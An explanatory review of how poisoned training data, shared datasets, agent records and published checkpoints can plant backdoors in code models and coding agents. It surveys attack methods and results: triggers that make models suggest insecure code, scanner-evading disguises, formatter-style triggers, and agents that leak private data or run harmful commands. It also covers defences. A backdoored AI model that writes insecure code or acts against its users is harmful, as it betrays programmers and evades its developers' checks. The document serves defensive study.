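# Supply-chain attacks through poisoned training data for code models, and why their effects are hard to predict

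## What does it mean to poison a code model's training data?

A code model is a language model that people use to write, complete, explain or repair software. Some only suggest the next few lines in an editor, while others work as coding agents, which can also run commands and edit files. Both kinds learn from large collections of text, much of it code that strangers have published on the internet. Data poisoning means placing data in such a collection to change what the trained model does. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers, because the developer collects the poisoned files along with millions of harmless ones. The developer then trains on all of them and releases a model with behavior that nobody at the company intended.

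### How a code model learns

A model handles code as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes the basic training task, which is to predict the next token. At each position t, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written P(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t). Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This reduces the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 6.9 for a probability of 0.001 and about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9.

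Many code models are also trained to fill in the middle of a passage, given its beginning and end, because a programmer's cursor usually has code on both sides.

The training loss doesn't measure whether a text is correct, safe or honest, so a line of sabotage counts as much as a line of careful engineering. If a pattern appears only in certain kinds of files, the model lowers its loss by learning both the pattern and the kinds of files it appears in. This is how a model learns to write French comments in French projects, and a backdoor forms in the same way.

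### The stages of training

The training pipeline is the sequence of data collection, pretraining, and post-training that produces a deployed model. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, has documented one such pipeline in detail in *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026). The training set of about 10.6 trillion tokens contains openly licensed source files from public repositories, web pages from the Common Crawl archive, mathematical texts, and synthetic material such as artificial code reviews and explanations.

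Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict all this text. JetBrains ran it in three phases and raised the share of code from 23 percent to 42 and then 59 percent. The model trained on the raw source files three times, so any file from a public repository, good or bad, had three chances to influence the weights.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA that trains the model on hundreds of billions of tokens of longer material, such as whole repositories, build logs and records of coding agents at work. The largest share, about 41 percent, comes from pull requests on public GitHub projects, which are changes that contributors proposed and maintainers accepted. Developers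 have good reason to want this data, because midtraining on 500 billion tokens raised the smaller of NVIDIA's two models from 60.7 to 64.5 percent of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

Post-training turns the result into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. Mellum 2's rewards came from mathematics problems and from coding tasks whose answers a computer can check by running them. The developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point. If the developer publishes a checkpoint, others may download it and train it further.

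### The vocabulary, on a harmless example

Suppose a prankster wants a code model to name its loop counters "marmalade" whenever a comment in the file mentions a lighthouse. The prankster publishes 200 small programs that each contain a comment about a lighthouse and loop counters named "marmalade". A developer collects a million files, including these 200, and trains a model on them.

If the prank works, the model has a *backdoor*, a learned behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. That condition, here the mention of a lighthouse, is the *trigger*, and the variable name `marmalade` is the *payload*. A real attacker would prefer a payload that weakens the user's software, but the mechanism is the same. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, add that a trigger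 has to be rare in normal use. If the prankster had chosen a common word as the trigger, `marmalade` would appear so often that users would soon complain.

The *poison rate* is the share of the training set that is poisoned. If 200 files in a million are poisoned, the rate is 0.02 percent. If the developer collects ten million files instead and the number of poisoned files stays at 200, the rate drops to 0.002 percent. Whether an attack works could depend on either the poison rate or the number of poisoned files, and experiments are needed to find out which.

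To measure the *attack success rate*, an experimenter gives the model 100 programming requests that mention a lighthouse and counts how many answers contain the payload. If "marmalade" appears in 93 of them, the rate is 93 percent. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define the rate more generally as the average of a success function, which scores each answer between 0 and 1 under a rule that the attacker or experimenter chooses. The rule determines, for example, whether "marmalade_2" counts, or whether "marmalade" counts if it appears only in a comment. Studies with different rules can report different rates for equally strong backdoors, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

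The experimenter also tests the model on requests without the trigger, and Fendley and colleagues call this measure clean performance. For example, the model might solve 71 of 100 ordinary tasks both before and after the poisoning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains that a backdoor that ruins ordinary accuracy is of little use to an attacker, because the model's owner would notice. Another measure, persistence, is the attack success rate after a later change to the model, such as more training on clean data.

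*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) includes an experiment with CodeBERT, an early and small code model, on code summarisation. Without a defence, every attack had a 100 percent success rate, even at a poison rate of 1 percent. This shows that code models can learn backdoors very reliably, but it is weak evidence about large modern agents, which train on far more data and in more stages.

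### Why this is a supply-chain attack

Almost every program depends on packages that somebody else wrote, and those packages depend on others. In a software supply-chain attack, the victim installs trusted software that an attacker has already altered. The usual routes are compromised dependencies, build systems and distribution channels, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a 2022 case in which a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, let attackers take users' SSH keys, the files programmers use to log in to remote machines.

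A code model has upstream ingredients of the same sort, including its training files and often an existing model on which it is built. Of the 23 code models whose training stages the 2025 survey tabulates, 16 continued the training of an existing model, in some cases the developer's own. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding agent built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor picked it for how efficiently it runs and for its scores on predicting code, coding knowledge and keeping track of a program's state. A backdoored model can do well on quality tests like these. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* cites earlier research in which a maliciously trained checkpoint passed standard validation.

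A poisoned model is harder to inspect than a compromised software package. Once somebody suspects a package, an engineer can open it, find the lines that copy the keys, delete them and publish a clean version. A model has no source code that shows the effect of each training file. The 200 lighthouse files each shifted a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and a million other files shifted the same weights. The resulting file has no readable entry for "marmalade". Researchers can search the weights for statistical traces, but that is much harder than reading a program.

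*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) concludes that nobody can check model weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. The claim about rolling back is slightly too strong, because a developer who has kept earlier checkpoints can return to a clean one if they know when the poison came in. Both this paper and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommend that developers sign their weights and training data. A signature helps against someone who swaps the file on its way to the user, but not against poison that was in the training data from the start, because the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model.

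Downloaded models can also carry ordinary malware, such as code that runs as soon as a user loads the file, and conventional scanners can look for it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) distinguishes conventional attacks of this kind on web software, which inject executable malware, from poisoned data and backdoored models, which change the behaviour of the model itself.

### What people confuse with data poisoning

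A coding agent reads many texts while it works, including project documentation, web pages and error messages. If one of them contains an instruction to name every counter "marmalade", the agent may follow it, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. This is *prompt injection*. It happens while the model is in use and does not change the weights. The effect ends once the user removes the text and starts a fresh session, and users who never loaded the text are unaffected. By contrast, a backdoor from poisoned training data is present in every copy of the model and returns whenever the trigger does. The terminology can blur this distinction. Vassilev and colleagues use "knowledge base poisoning" for planting documents in a database that an AI system searches while it answers, which involves no training. A single malicious web page could also be used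 for both attacks, if an agent reads it today and a crawler collects it for next year's training set.

*Direct editing of the weights* requires access to the model itself. The attacker changes the model's numbers or trains it with a procedure of the attacker's own design, then passes on the finished checkpoint. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning, and they complain that some researchers use "poisoning" only for data attacks while others include both. An attacker who edits a model can test the backdoor before releasing it, whereas one who poisons data has to hope that an unknown developer will collect the files and train on them in a way that lets the backdoor form. High success rates from model poisoning are therefore weak evidence of what a stranger with a few public repositories could achieve. Fendley and colleagues also note that even many papers on data poisoning assume the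 attacker knows the victim's training procedure. Models poisoned in either way may look alike from outside, so a search for backdoors has to allow for both origins.

Poisoning is hardest to distinguish from *insecure code that the model learned from ordinary programmers' mistakes*. Public repositories are full of bugs, and a model that predicts the next token well will reproduce the common ones. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* reports that models often generate code as if security were optional, and that asking for secure code in the prompt does not solve this. Vassilev and colleagues leave such flaws out of their classification because no attacker is involved. The broader term *contamination* covers harmful material that enters training data, whether or not anyone aimed it at a model.

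One insecure line of output is not enough to tell which of these causes produced it. That takes a pattern across many outputs and, above all, a comparison with a clean model. Marmalade is an easy payload to study because a clean model never writes it. Suppose instead that the payload is a common security mistake, which a clean model makes in 30 percent of the triggered tests and the poisoned model makes in 45 percent. The attack success rate would be 45 percent, but the poison would account for only 15 percentage points of it. A study that leaves out the clean model's figure makes its attack look stronger than it is. The opposite error is also possible, since a developer who is used to careless code from models may mistake a working backdoor for ordinary carelessness.

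### Backdoors and general damage

Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attack to 2006, when it targeted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Other researchers then attacked spam filters with training examples of "spam" that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, so that the filter began to block real messages. These attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, make the whole system worse until people stop using it. Backdoor attacks, which rely on a hidden trigger, came later. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained an image classifier to give a wrong answer whenever a small patch appeared in the picture, and others have since applied the idea to code completion.

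General damage is much easier to notice because developers constantly measure their models. Singhal and colleagues, for example, tracked general knowledge, mathematics, coding and common sense throughout midtraining to catch any decline. Poison that made a model worse at everything would probably show up in such scores before release, and the developer could discard the checkpoint. The marmalade backdoor would not change any of these scores. Experimenters sometimes combine the two in a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish only after the trigger, because gibberish is easy to count.

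An attack can also be narrow without a planted trigger. The prankster might target every program that sorts a list, even if nobody mentions a lighthouse. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, meaning that the attacker changes nothing in the user's input and relies on requests that occur naturally. Far more users would then encounter the payload, and any of them might report it.

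## Where in the training pipeline can malicious data enter?

Almost anyone can add to some of the data used to train a code model, for example by publishing a repository or commenting on a web page. Only a few people rate the answers of a company's unreleased model. The open datasets tend to be the largest, so a stranger's files make up a tiny share of them, and those files must also pass several automated filters. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a hundred malicious examples can make up a noticeable share of one.

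### Web and repository crawls

Much openly available training code comes from The Stack, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* ranks as the most influential resource for pretraining code models. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) describe its second version in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. They extracted the latest version of every GitHub repository archived by Software Heritage, a non-profit that regularly copies public source code, and added bug discussions, pull requests, notebooks and documentation. Anyone with a GitHub account can therefore add content to the sources of this dataset.

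People looked at very little of the data. Fifteen volunteers inspected about 1,000 file types and threw out 130 of them, but they were looking for low-quality data rather than sabotage. Programs removed very long files, machine-generated files and files that consisted mostly of encoded data, and a virus scan removed another 0.009 percent of files. The training set for the largest StarCoder 2 model still held 528 million files in 32 popular languages. A virus scanner detects known malicious programs, so it would not normally flag an ordinary function with a subtle weakness. According to *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model trained on the first version of The Stack, that dataset may contain undetected malicious code.

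Developers can trace more of The Stack v2 than of most training sets. Lozhkov and colleagues published an identifier for every source file, so anyone who suspects a file can look up where it came from. Software Heritage computes these identifiers from the files' contents, so they can reveal whether a file was swapped later, but not whether it was malicious from the start. The bug discussions are harder to trace because Lozhkov and colleagues replaced usernames with numbers to protect privacy, so a reader can't tell whether one person wrote suspicious comments in several discussions.

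Bad files are harder to remove from training data once they have been copied. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) lists several smaller versions of The Stack v2 that the dataset's builders made by removing duplicates and filtering, and a bad file in the full dataset can pass into any of them. *StarCoder* mentions a similar problem when authors ask for their code to be removed, since other people may have copied it into their own repositories.

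Researchers often take for granted that attackers can get malicious data into a training set through public repositories. The attack in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), for example, works only if an attacker can spread malicious examples through these repositories and developers then collect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an outsider could get data into a large training set, and found two weaknesses in how people distributed such sets at the time.

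Some image datasets consist of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images afresh, often when the list is years old. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. In 2023, it would have cost 60 dollars to control 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few such domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

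The other weakness concerned Wikipedia's periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the revert keeps the vandalised text permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of the articles in an English snapshot, and a median of 8.2 percent across other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

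After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let users check whether a file has changed. The check also rejects images that somebody has merely resized. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The check doesn't work for a general web crawl such as Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted earlier version to compare against. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already exploited expired domains and found none. Organised attempts to poison web crawls have appeared since, such as Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to serve bad data to AI crawlers.

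Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route for which the attacker needs no website at all, namely public comment sections. They estimated the chance that a poisoned comment would end up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

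The figure 0.034 is the share of pages with a comment section among 181,857 that Graf and colleagues sampled from Common Crawl. To estimate the other two figures, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of the pages. When software converted the pages to plain text, 71.9 percent of the poisoned comments survived. The pages then went through the filters of Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Rules on properties such as length and repetition let through 28.8 percent of the pages, a test for English let through 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1 percent of what remained, leaving 5.5 percent of the pages. With their original comments, 7.2 percent of pages passed, so the filters rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

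Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. This comparison overstates the attacker's reach, because it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl. An attacker would have to try about 750 pages for each document that reached the training set. Automated posting makes such numbers conceivable, especially if a small absolute number of documents is enough, as some pretraining experiments suggest. But Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be too high, because their simulation left out any defences against bots that a real site might have. The estimate also rests on a single set of filters. The researchers ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the plain text that the pipeline extracts does not include them.

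For an attack to work, malicious data must get into the training set and also affect the finished model, and later training can weaken that effect. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with added comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After both models were fine-tuned on clean conversations, the gap shrank to 54.0 versus 51.3 percent. These were small general-purpose models, and a slight preference for a company is very different from a backdoor that writes insecure code. Only the estimate of how much malicious text gets into the training set carries over to code models, because many of them also train on Common Crawl.

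Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison that looked unnatural, such as strings meant to make a model output nonsense, but left the meaning of about two thirds of the false claims intact.

### Shared fine-tuning datasets

Fine-tuning datasets contain examples of good work for a model to imitate, and developers often download them from public hubs or buy them from vendors. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of these examples are malicious. They also tested attacks through the websites and tools an agent uses while collecting training data, and through models that developers obtain with a backdoor already in them. Their agents, which browsed websites and used customer-service tools, were not code models as such, but coding agents also learn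 from records that pair what the agent saw at each step with what it did.

In what Boisvert and colleagues call direct data poisoning, the attacker poses as a data provider. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a plain-language account of the same research, describes someone contributing poisoned records to an open-source dataset that developers trust. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems or details of the training run. They only need to know which actions the agent can take, and for many agents that information is public.

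Boisvert and colleagues used the simulated shop in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to handle customers' requests, as one of their two test settings. They collected 4,000 records of successful work and added poisoned ones, in which the agent responded to a trigger by sending private information to an outside server. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on this data and tested it on 115 new tasks. The attack success rate was zero with 40 poisoned records, 1.0 percent with 80, and 97.1 percent with 100, which is 2.5 percent of the size of the clean set.

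The other setting was WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing web agents. Its training data had 45,000 single steps, and poisoning 454 of them, or 1 percent, gave the attack a success rate of 99.1 percent. The smallest number of poisoned steps that had any effect was 225. In both settings, the poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who watched only that score would not have noticed the attack. Larger models were no more resistant. With 200 poisoned records in the shop setting, the attack's success rate was 47 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and above 99 percent for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

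Developers can screen data before training, so Boisvert and colleagues ran their data through four guardrail models, which are language models that flag harmful content. On the web data, the best model caught 7.5 percent of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 9.3 percent of the clean ones. On the shop data, the same model caught 7.8 percent and wrongly flagged 51.8 percent, because ordinary retail records contain many addresses and card numbers. The harmful action was a call to an outside service. Many legitimate agents make such calls routinely, so this one looks wrong only to someone who knows what the customer asked for.

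A developer who downloads a shared dataset can keep it and search it again later, but people who download only the finished model usually cannot search its training data unless its maker has published it.

### Records of agents at work

Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a strong model (the teacher) do tasks and then train a cheaper model (the student) on the records. NVIDIA's midtraining recipe, for instance, includes records of coding agents at work. The teacher reads material that strangers wrote, so malicious data can enter the records. This risk is less obvious than that of a stranger's upload because the developer controls the teacher, the student and the storage.

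Boisvert and colleagues call the resulting attack *environment poisoning*. The attacker places an instruction in a web page or tool that they control and the teacher uses. If the teacher follows it, its record shows a harmful action as part of an apparently successful task. The developer adds the record to the training set and the student learns from it, so the effect of the prompt injection persists in the student's weights after the teacher's session ends.

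In the shop setting, 200 of 4,000 records were poisoned in this way, and in the web setting, 1,242 of about 54,000 were. The web records had also passed two checks by other language models. One model described what the agent was trying to do, and the other judged whether the record made sense. After fine-tuning, the student models followed the planted instruction in 100 percent of the shop tests and about 92 percent of the web tests.

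The planted instruction also served as the trigger, so some of this success is ordinary prompt injection. To measure how much, Boisvert and colleagues tried the same instruction on the students without the poisoned training. It worked in 17 percent of the shop tests and 41 percent of the web tests. The increase with poisoned training is large, but I would not credit all of it to the poison, because fine-tuning also made the students far better at taking actions in general. A student trained on clean records would have been a better comparison.

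The planted instruction remains in the record, so a filter can look for it. The guardrail model AprielGuard flagged 69.3 percent of the poisoned web records and none of the clean ones. On the shop data, the most sensitive guardrail caught only 20.8 percent of the poisoned records and wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones. Boisvert and colleagues infer from their direct-poisoning tests that enough poisoned records would remain after filtering for an attack. This inference is more convincing for the shop data than for the web data. In the shop data, 158 poisoned records would remain, and 100 had been enough. For the web data, they compare the number remaining with the smallest number that had any effect at all.

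### Human preference data

Developers also ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a separate reward model to predict these choices, and then reward the main model for answers that score well. The people who supply these preferences are mostly hired raters, but users also contribute by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A dishonest rater could mark insecure code as the better answer, but can usually choose only between answers that a model has already written. Developers can also give the same pair to several raters and look for those who disagree with the rest. Outsiders can rarely run such checks because commercial developers seldom release the comparisons.

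There is less direct evidence about this entry point for code models than about the others. Preferences also matter less for code than for conversation, because a computer can run a program and test it, as JetBrains did when it trained Mellum 2. The risk then comes from the people who write the tasks and tests, since the model is still rewarded for insecure code if the test accepts it.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) covers a related case, in which coding agents rewrite their own tools after attempting a shared benchmark. Agents that attempted one poisoned benchmark picked up an unnecessarily permissive way of loading configuration files and kept using it in new tasks. Another benchmark had tests that required a hidden way to export data. Neither of the two models tested on it came to insert this backdoor into new work by default, although one built a tool that would have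 done so but never used it. The poison here affects an agent's tools rather than its weights, but a benchmark can be an entry point for both.

### Downloaded checkpoints

Anyone can upload a checkpoint to a public model hub, and a developer who builds on it inherits whatever its maker trained into it. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives further training by fine-tuning heavily poisoned agents on clean data. The poison rates were 50 percent in the shop setting and 25 percent in the web setting. They fine-tuned the shop agents on records from τ-bench's simulated airline and on general examples of tool use. After as many as 5,000 of these, the attack success rate on airline tasks was still above 90 percent. In the web setting it stayed at 100 percent, even though the clean data came from the same source as the original training set.

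A defence called Watch the Weights looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning has changed a model. When tested, it caught every attack, but it also flagged 97 percent of the harmless airline tasks and all of the harmless web tasks, because the clean examples used to define normal behaviour were too different from the real tasks.

*Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a paper from the 2026 software engineering conference ICSE, reports the same kind of inheritance in code encoders. An encoder such as CodeBERT turns a piece of code into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and users fine-tune it for a particular task. In this attack, the backdoor is already in the encoder and the user's own training data are clean, so searching those data for poison would find nothing. Across three pretrained models and three software engineering tasks,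 the average attack success rate was 91.62 percent, while ordinary performance fell by 1.26 percent. Encoders are much smaller and simpler than current coding agents, so these percentages may not apply to agents.

Microsoft has since studied coding agents themselves. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study of checkpoints that an attacker has fine-tuned and published.

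A backdoored chat model can only produce harmful text, but a backdoored coding agent can also act through its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out the actions it requests. If the agent writes a request in the standard tool format, the harness will execute it, often with all the user's permissions. Syros and colleagues tested this attack on two open-weight models in three harnesses, with payloads that exposed data, tampered with the system or made it unusable. The attack succeeded up to 96.2 percent of the time, and the backdoor could work across harnesses or in only one.

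Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training method as well as the data. The attacker needs that control because poisoned fine-tuning alone made the models worse at programming, and it took a round of reinforcement learning to repair the damage. They conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. But some of their finished poisoned models beat the clean baseline on standard benchmarks, so a user comparing checkpoints by score would have had reason to choose a poisoned one.

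A malicious checkpoint doesn't require poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, involves no retraining (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026), so there is no training set to inspect. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect the altered weights.

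### Access and visibility compared

| Entry point | Access an attacker needs | Usual inspection | What a later developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository crawls | An account on a public code host | Automated filters and virus scans, with few human checks | Individual files and their origins if the dataset is open; otherwise little |
| Web crawls | A website, or a page that accepts public contributions | Automated filters for language and quality | The text and its web address if the dataset is open, though the live page may have changed |
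| Shared fine-tuning datasets | The ability to publish or contribute examples | Checks by maintainers and users, which vary widely | Every example, for those who have the dataset; usually nothing for those who have only the model |
| Records of agents at work | Influence over a page or tool that the collecting agent uses | Automated checks of whether the task succeeded and the record makes sense | The full record, if the developer keeps and shares it |
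| Human preference data | A role as a rater, or an account that can give feedback | Comparison between raters | Rarely more than the finished model |
| Downloaded checkpoints | The ability to publish a model that others adopt | Benchmarks and malware scans | The weights and the maker's description, but often no training data |

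## What have poisoned code models been shown to write?

Most experiments have tried to make a code model suggest insecure code to a programmer working on security-sensitive code. Others have made models describe code misleadingly, or give wrong answers about whether code is defective, copied or relevant to a search. Syros and colleagues showed that coding agents can also run harmful commands, but most published work concerns output that a person reads before using it.

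### Insecure suggestions

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked two systems that suggest the next piece of code in an editor. One was Pythia, which Microsoft had deployed in Visual Studio, and the other used GPT-2, an early language model with more than 100 million parameters. The poisoned models suggested insecure settings. For example, when a programmer had to choose a mode for a standard encryption cipher, the poisoned model recommended ECB, which encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption.

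The attack took the GPT-2 system from never ranking ECB first to always ranking it first. A narrower attack, aimed at a single software project, made the model rank ECB first 73 percent of the time inside that project and almost never elsewhere. Both results come from model poisoning, in which Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on poisoned files. They found that data poisoning could change the suggestions too. Neither kind of poisoning noticeably lowered the systems' overall accuracy.

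These systems only had to pick one setting from a list. Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, worked with models that write whole lines and functions. They fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, on 80,000 Python files that included 160 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 0.2 percent. The payloads covered four common weaknesses:

- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser
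- path traversal, which exposes files outside the intended folder
- unsafe deserialisation, where loading a data file can run code hidden in it
- SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database query

For each weakness, the model completed 40 unfinished files that were not in its training data. The attack counted as successful on a file if at least one of the model's ten suggestions for it contained the payload.

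Aghakhani and colleagues showed that a model can learn insecure code from files in which a security scanner finds nothing wrong. In their Covert attack, the poisoned files contained no insecure code that would ever run, yet the success rate on a model with 350 million parameters was 41.3 percent. Simple, an openly insecure version of the same data, had an only slightly higher success rate, 41.9 percent. In TrojanPuzzle, the complete payload appeared nowhere in the poisoned files, but the model still produced it for 20.4 percent of the test files. The original model, before any fine-tuning, averaged 3.75 percent on the same test. On a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the attacks' success rates were slightly lower, at 34.6 percent for Covert, 35.4 percent for Simple and 18.5 percent for TrojanPuzzle.

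The cross-site scripting payload was the hardest to teach. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to its rarity, since it appeared only seven times in the 18,310 public repositories they collected, compared with 504 times for the path traversal payload. If they are right, such an attack works best with mistakes that programmers already make, which are also the hardest to tell from ordinary carelessness.

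Poisoning did not consistently reduce normal performance. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the poisoned 350-million-parameter models solved 14.6 percent when allowed 50 attempts at each, while a model fine-tuned on clean data solved 17.7 percent. Among the larger models, the poisoned ones solved over 34 percent, compared with 31.7 percent after clean fine-tuning.

In all these attacks, the finished model writes a recognisable mistake, which a scanner can catch before the programmer accepts it. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack that teaches models to write insecure code in a disguised form. Five conventional scanners missed the disguised code, and GPT-4 also missed one version of it.

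CodeBreaker used the smaller CodeGen model, again with 160 poisoned files out of 80,000. After one pass over the training data, the model included a payload disguised to evade conventional scanners in 178 of 400 triggered suggestions (44.5 percent). The payload appeared in at least one of ten suggestions for 25 of the 40 test files (62.5 percent). An undisguised payload appeared in 154 suggestions under the same conditions, so the disguise did not weaken the attack.

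How well the backdoor stayed hidden depended on the trigger. When the trigger was a particular sentence in a comment, at most 2 of 400 suggestions made without the trigger contained the payload. When it was a line of program code, 30 to 80 of 400 did, though further training reduced this to between 9 and 15. The poisoned models did about as well as a clean one on HumanEval.

CodeBreaker's disguises work less well against newer models. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 disguise 150 pieces of insecure code so that GPT-4 would not detect them, then showed them to several models without naming the weakness. GPT-4 found 12 percent of the weaknesses, while GPT-5 mini found 95 percent. Newer models may not keep this advantage, because the researchers also got GPT-5 to write a disguised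 payload that GPT-5 did not detect.

### Why insecure code that works is hard to notice

Programmers usually notice a broken suggestion because the program won't start or a test fails, and they then look for the cause. An insecure suggestion can pass every test the programmer wrote, because those tests usually check whether the software works as it should for ordinary users.

With ECB, for instance, the program encrypts and decrypts a message without an error, so a test that compares the original with the decrypted text passes. Someone would notice the fault only by examining the encrypted data for repeated patterns or by already knowing that ECB is a bad choice. Another of Schuster and colleagues' payloads was a setting that uses too few rounds of computation to turn a password into an encryption key, which makes the password easier for an attacker to guess. The user sees no fault, and the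 program runs slightly faster.

The insecure suggestion can also look familiar. Schuster and colleagues note that one outdated protocol setting has almost the same name as a safe one, and older programs still use it. A programmer who checks the suggestion against existing code may find the same line there and be reassured.

Poisoned models have written malicious code that works. Yan and colleagues (2024) checked CodeBreaker's output by hand. For two versions of the attack, one disguised to evade conventional scanners and the other to evade GPT-4 accessed through its API, 93 to 98 percent of the malicious suggestions were fully functional. The figure was 85 to 89 percent for a third version, which used a more elaborate disguise to evade detection by the ChatGPT website. Many of that version's failures were incomplete suggestions, partly because the experiment limited their length.

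Coding benchmarks have the same weakness. HumanEval counts an answer as correct if it passes a set of test cases, so a function with a security hole can pass even if the prompt contains the trigger.

### A trigger that the programmer supplies

Many of these backdoors need a particular phrase or line of code in the programmer's file, and the attacker has no way to put it there. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) instead used the layout of the code as the trigger. Python programmers often run an automatic formatter, which arranges spaces and line breaks in a fixed style without changing what the program does. A programmer who uses the formatter the attacker chose therefore activates the backdoor without typing anything unusual. Among the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, 68 percent of those that contain code and accept contributions require a particular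 style.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which led a ranking of open code models in May 2025. Tran and colleagues made a separate poisoned model for each of five weaknesses. They tested each model on real Python files in which the weakness could plausibly occur, and on a random selection of real files, most of which had little to do with the weakness. The table shows the percentage of completions in which CodeQL, a widely used security scanner, found the weakness.

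| Weakness | Original model, trigger style | Poisoned model, trigger style | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger style, random files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor input checks | 3.4 | 90.9 | 5.8 | 46.8 |
| Path traversal | 3.5 | 64.8 | 5.4 | 29.8 |
| Command injection | 0.0 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 30.8 |
| Cross-site scripting | 0.3 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 83.2 |
| SQL injection | 4.2 | 35.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

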